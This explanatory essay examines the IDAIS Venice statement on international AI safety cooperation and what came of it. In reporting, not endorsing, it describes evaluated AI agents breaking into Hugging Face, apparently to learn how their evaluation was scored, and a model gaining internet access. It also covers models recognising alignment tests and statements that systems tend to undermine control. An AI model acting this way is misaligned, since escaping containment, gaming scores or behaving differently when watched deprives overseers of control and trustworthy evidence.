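The simplest objection to the Venice claim is that firms can keep safety methods secret, and a secret method is not a public good. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies may invest less in safety if everyone expects them to give the results away. The reply is that everyone shares the outcome even if a firm keeps its method secret, and that secrecy can harm the firm if a rival's unsafe model causes a disaster. In the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, attribute this to a clear common interest and to the early locks being simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Modern AI safety techniques may be harder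 to separate from the models they protect.

Another difficulty is that "safety" means different things in Beijing and Washington. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and China's rules for generative AI extend to political content that Washington would not call a safety matter. The disagreement also extends beyond these two countries. Global Network Initiative's *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* describes a meeting where many participants, particularly from the Global South, cared most about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. But states need only agree on the part they want to work on. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, without needing a common theory of AI safety. A workshop summary, *Concordia AI and AI Verify Foundation AI Safety and Risk Management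 Workshop*, calls views of AI risk in different regions "fundamentally compatible", although Concordia promotes international cooperation and might be expected to say so.

The most serious objection is that safety work can make AI more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots less likely to produce harmful text and also much more useful. A model that follows instructions reliably is also a better component for a weapon. Blomquist and colleagues reply that some safety work, including monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response and shutdown mechanisms, is fairly separate from capabilities. They consider research on alignment (making a model's goals match its designers' intentions) and on supervising very capable systems much harder to separate. Their reply only partly answers the objection, because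 the Venice signatories wanted "deep and foundational research" to guarantee safety, and much of that research is hard to separate from capabilities.

Joint work can also leak secrets. To test whether a model could attack a country's power grid, for example, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak. Testing methods can be sensitive too, because a rival may be able to use a method for finding a model's full abilities to get more out of its own models. Asking a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks. Bucknall and colleagues suggest choosing less sensitive subjects and limiting what each side can see. They cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

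### Where rivals could work together

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether cooperation in each of four areas of technical work could advance AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Work with less risk | A main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | A partner hides a backdoor that lets it fake compliance |
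| Protocols | Agreeing on a definition of an AI incident | States bend the standards to favour their own companies |
| Infrastructure | Sharing software for running tests | A partner misuses shared computers or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Building tests for false or biased content | Tests of cyber abilities reveal national secrets |

They judged verification and protocols the easier areas for cooperation, without ruling out the other two. For verification, they proposed developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make it harder to hide a backdoor. They also found that scientists already cooperate more than governments. In 2017, China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

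The paper is not independent support for the Venice statement. Four of its 22 authors had signed the statement: Bengio, Robert Trager, Saad Siddiqui and Conor McGurk. Bengio had helped convene the first dialogue in the series, and Siddiqui and McGurk work for the Safe AI Forum, which hosted the Venice meeting. The paper cites the Venice dialogue as a place where people proposed verification as an area for cooperation. Trager also co-wrote the paper by Blomquist and colleagues, whose other authors include Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a signatory of the Manhattan Declaration.

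Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of cooperation in each area for later research, but the safest work to share may not be the most useful. Sharing protocols carries little risk largely because their content is already common knowledge. Verification looks more valuable because it could give each state evidence that the other is complying with an agreement, but methods for checking how a rival uses its AI chips were still at an early stage.

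## Which of its proposals have been carried out?

As of December 2026, nobody has carried out any of the three IDAIS Venice proposals in full. Parts of the safety assurance framework exist in European law and in voluntary promises by American companies. Work on emergency preparedness has produced only talks and declarations, and no research fund is close to the size the signatories wanted. Most of this work either began before September 2024 or followed a series of alarming incidents in 2026. No government appears to have credited the Venice statement for any of it.

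### Emergencies

In October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Hinton and Bengio had asked for something very similar in Venice two years earlier, which strongly suggests that no such body had been created since.

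The closest thing to a meeting of national authorities is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Governments had already agreed to create it in Seoul that May, so it did not result from the Venice statement. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests, but most of them have no power to give companies orders. In December 2025 they dropped "safety" from the name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Even close allies have had trouble working together. The Trump administration had blocked American laboratories from giving Britain's institute early access to their models, and it lifted the block only in October 2026, Reuters reported.

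China is not a member. Its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. The association does not test models itself, though some of its members do. It gives foreign institutes a Chinese organization to talk to, but it is not the authority that the Venice signatories wanted each country to have.

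The United States and China have started to discuss AI emergencies directly. On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries had set up an official AI dialogue and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that he did not explain how the system would work. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents after the two presidents met later that month, according to Axios, but it is still unclear what would count as an incident, who would report it and how quickly.

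A researcher at Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a system would require the two sides to admit that they share some vulnerabilities, but not to trust each other first. It would still need named contacts and agreed categories of incident. A line of communication is also useless if nobody answers, as in 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The companies would usually learn of an AI incident first, but they have no part in the plan so far.

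Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were among those that promised to share alerts about serious incidents. However, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

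One reason for the slow progress may be that many governments have other priorities. The United Nations collected more than 1,500 written submissions before it held a global dialogue on AI governance in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first. Most of the other groups put safety first.

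### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, about 700 agents took part, apparently mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Gillian Hadfield, one of the Venice signatories, had asked in 2024 who people would call in an AI emergency. OpenAI had no international body to call. The European Commission reportedly had to ask the company how it contained and tested its models, and was still asking in October.

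Under the Venice scheme, OpenAI would have reported the break-in to an American authority, which would have warned its counterparts abroad. The signatories did not limit incident reporting to released models, so the requirement should have applied even though the agents were still under evaluation. The scheme might not have prevented the break-in, however. If a safety case is due only before deployment, OpenAI would not yet have had to submit one for these agents, and the proposed monitoring would have begun only after release.

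### Assurance

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a month before the Venice meeting, comes closest to the safety assurance framework. Developers must notify the Commission when they train a model with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is a form of model registration. They must also test such models for serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to restrict sales closely resembles the Venice idea of using access to markets as a penalty, though under the Act a single authority applies it directly to companies.

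The Act does not require independent experts to approve a safety case, and it may not cover what happens inside a laboratory. It exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers evaluations like OpenAI's. But the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters in October that the Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which may soon test whether the Act has this gap.

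OpenAI has adopted safety cases voluntarily. In September 2026 it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models after one gained limited internet access. Two months later, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a system of safety cases, with one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The first review comes earlier than it would under a rule that applies only to deployment. But the Venice proposal was meant to require a public authority to accept the developer's argument, and OpenAI's system has no such requirement.

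The White House accord of September 2026 also lacks a formal means of enforcement. Under it, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary safety measures. In December the White House said the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The auditors will be useful only if the companies give them the kind of access that the Venice signatories asked for.

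China already requires companies to assess generative AI services, but Singer and colleagues explain that its 2023 rules are mainly about politically sensitive content. China relies largely on voluntary commitments for other dangers. Seventeen Chinese companies made a set of safety promises in December 2024, and five more had joined by July 2025. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found that the companies describe how they keep these promises in fairly generic terms.

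The tests behind these assurances have become harder to trust. According to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, the 2026 edition of the international AI safety report that Bengio chairs warned that models increasingly recognise when people are studying them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

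This does not mean that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. But unless testers can rule that out, most of their results are weak evidence of how it behaves when it has no such suspicion. By the rule that Eypasch and colleagues recommended to surgeons, 3,000 clean test runs mean that a model's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 120 are left, and the same rule gives an upper limit of 1 in 40. At a million requests a day, that raises the limit from 1,000 failures a day to 25,000. Even this is optimistic, since a model may suspect a test without showing it.

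The finding supports the signatories' view that testing alone cannot guarantee safety. It also makes their remedy harder to apply, because a developer needs evidence for its safety case, and much of today's evidence comes from tests.

### Research and verification

There is no global fund of the kind the signatories proposed. The nearest equivalent is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its supporters include British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropists, and companies such as Anthropic and Amazon. This mix of funders is close to the one in the Venice statement, but the project is far smaller than the proposed fund. The institute itself, one of the best-funded bodies of its kind, had an annual budget of about £66 million in 2025.

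Global investment in AI in 2026 was on course to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy, according to the *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). The thirtieth-largest economy produces roughly half a trillion dollars a year, about 25,000 times the Alignment Project's £15 million (about $20 million). The comparison is a little unfair because much of the investment pays for data centres rather than research. But even a fund a thousand times larger would equal only about 4% of that half a trillion dollars, and the group had originally wanted a third of AI research budgets.

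Countries have had more success in agreeing on what to study. Singapore brought researchers together in 2025 and published *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) that May. It divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems once they are in use. The topics include secure facilities for testing, better ways to measure risk, and how to assess whether people could lose control of a system. Euronews (2025) reported that representatives from the United States, China and the EU attended, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. Rival states and leading developers therefore discussed safety research together, as the Venice signatories had hoped. Singaporean officials had signed the Venice statement, but that alone doesn't show that it led to the meeting.

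The consensus set priorities but provided no funding for them. Singapore held a second meeting in May 2026 with the stated aim of driving public and private investment so that safety research could keep pace with AI's capabilities.

Verification research has produced more designs than working tools. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways for states to check each other's compliance, including security features built into AI chips, separate devices that monitor the chips, and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed or a state found a way round it, the others might still catch a violation. But nobody had yet built or thoroughly tested many of these technologies.

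People inside the industry have come to a similar view. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow AI progress across all the leading developers. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Only two people from frontier companies had signed the Venice statement, so many more are now calling for international action. However, the employees wanted tools to control the pace of development, while the Venice signatories mainly wanted to check safety claims.

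### Shanghai and London

The scientists have met twice more. The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025, and the organisers' plan for a fifth in early 2026 led to a meeting at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the London statement in full. Each meeting had its own subject:

| | Venice, 2024 | Shanghai, 2025 | London, 2026 |
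|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Loss of control and malicious use | AI systems that deceive people and escape control | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors |
| Demands on developers | Safety cases above capability thresholds, audits, monitoring | Safety evaluations, simulated attacks, monitoring before and after release | Testing above cyber thresholds, delayed release where necessary, restricted access |
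| Action between states | Emergency agreements and a body to coordinate authorities | Verifiable red lines and a body to coordinate standards | Joint prevention, with particular responsibility for the United States and China |
| Research | Global funds for safety and verification | Systems that are safe by design | Stronger safeguards and defences |

The Shanghai statement kept the demand for safety assurance and the idea of an international body, but emergency agreements and research funds were no longer among its main proposals. The biggest change was on deception, which the Venice signatories had covered only by referring to the Beijing red lines. The Shanghai statement says that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had described such risks as largely in the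 future.

"Propensity" matters here because a model may be able to deceive its testers and never do so. The early-warning thresholds in the Venice statement covered only what a model could do. The Shanghai signatories wanted red lines for how a system behaves. Such red lines require evidence of what a system tends to do when nobody is testing it, and that evidence is hard to collect when a model detects signs of a test.

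The London statement filled one of the gaps in the Venice statement, which did not cover open-source models. It warns that a developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. It suggests removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-source models, but says this would not be enough on its own. It also calls for a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone" to govern the testing and delayed release of models with dangerous cyber abilities.

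The London signatories expected that within a year, non-state actors with very limited means would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. The Hugging Face break-in came three months later. The agents involved belonged to a developer that was supposed to be keeping them isolated, and no criminal or terrorist had used them. The incident was therefore closer to the loss of control that the scientists had warned about in Venice.

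### Did China use the statements?

Ya-Qin Zhang, one of the dialogues' conveners, has made the strongest claim for their influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, he said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. He must have meant the earlier Ditchley and Beijing statements, because the Venice text was only a week old. He named no specific policy, and as a convener he had an interest in the dialogues' success.

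China's first AI Safety Governance Framework appeared on 9 September 2024, the day after the Venice meeting ended, so the Venice statement cannot have prompted it. The Beijing red lines are a more plausible influence, since the framework also mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, the framework helped implement China's own Global AI Governance Initiative, which dates from October 2023, before the first IDAIS statement. The framework's technical measures also barely addressed these risks. A standards committee has since revised the framework, and *AI Safety in China* lists version 3.0 in September 2026.

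The best evidence for Zhang's claim comes from Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews. They credit Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi, who had all signed the Venice statement, with helping to build China's AI safety association. They say international meetings and statements, including the Ditchley statement, helped make AI safety a respectable subject in Chinese policy. However, the main steps they describe came before Venice: the Bletchley summit, a panel at a Beijing AI conference in June 2024, and a Communist Party decision that July to set up a system for supervising AI safety. They also think the government backed the association mostly because it wanted a voice in international discussions.

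Some of the dialogues' ideas may have come from Chinese policy rather than shaped it. Fu had led work on principles for safe and controllable AI by 2019. Xue chaired the advisory body behind China's 2021 ethical norms, which called for AI to remain under human control. Two signatories helped to write the paper on the Shanghai AI Laboratory's "45-degree law", with its yellow and red lines, but the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already presented the law in July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting.

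A later Chinese document reads much like the Venice statement. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, calls for emergency response, shared information about threats and mutual recognition of safety tests. But Concordia AI notes that the conference issued the plan, rather than the central government directly, and that nobody had publicly named the bodies that would implement it. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang said that AI itself should be an international public good, which is a broader claim than the Venice statement's claim about AI safety.

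The dialogues may now have a more direct way to influence Chinese policy. Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology signed the Shanghai statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Neither had signed the Venice statement. Their academy is a state think tank that advises on policy, helps write standards and promotes the Chinese companies' safety commitments.
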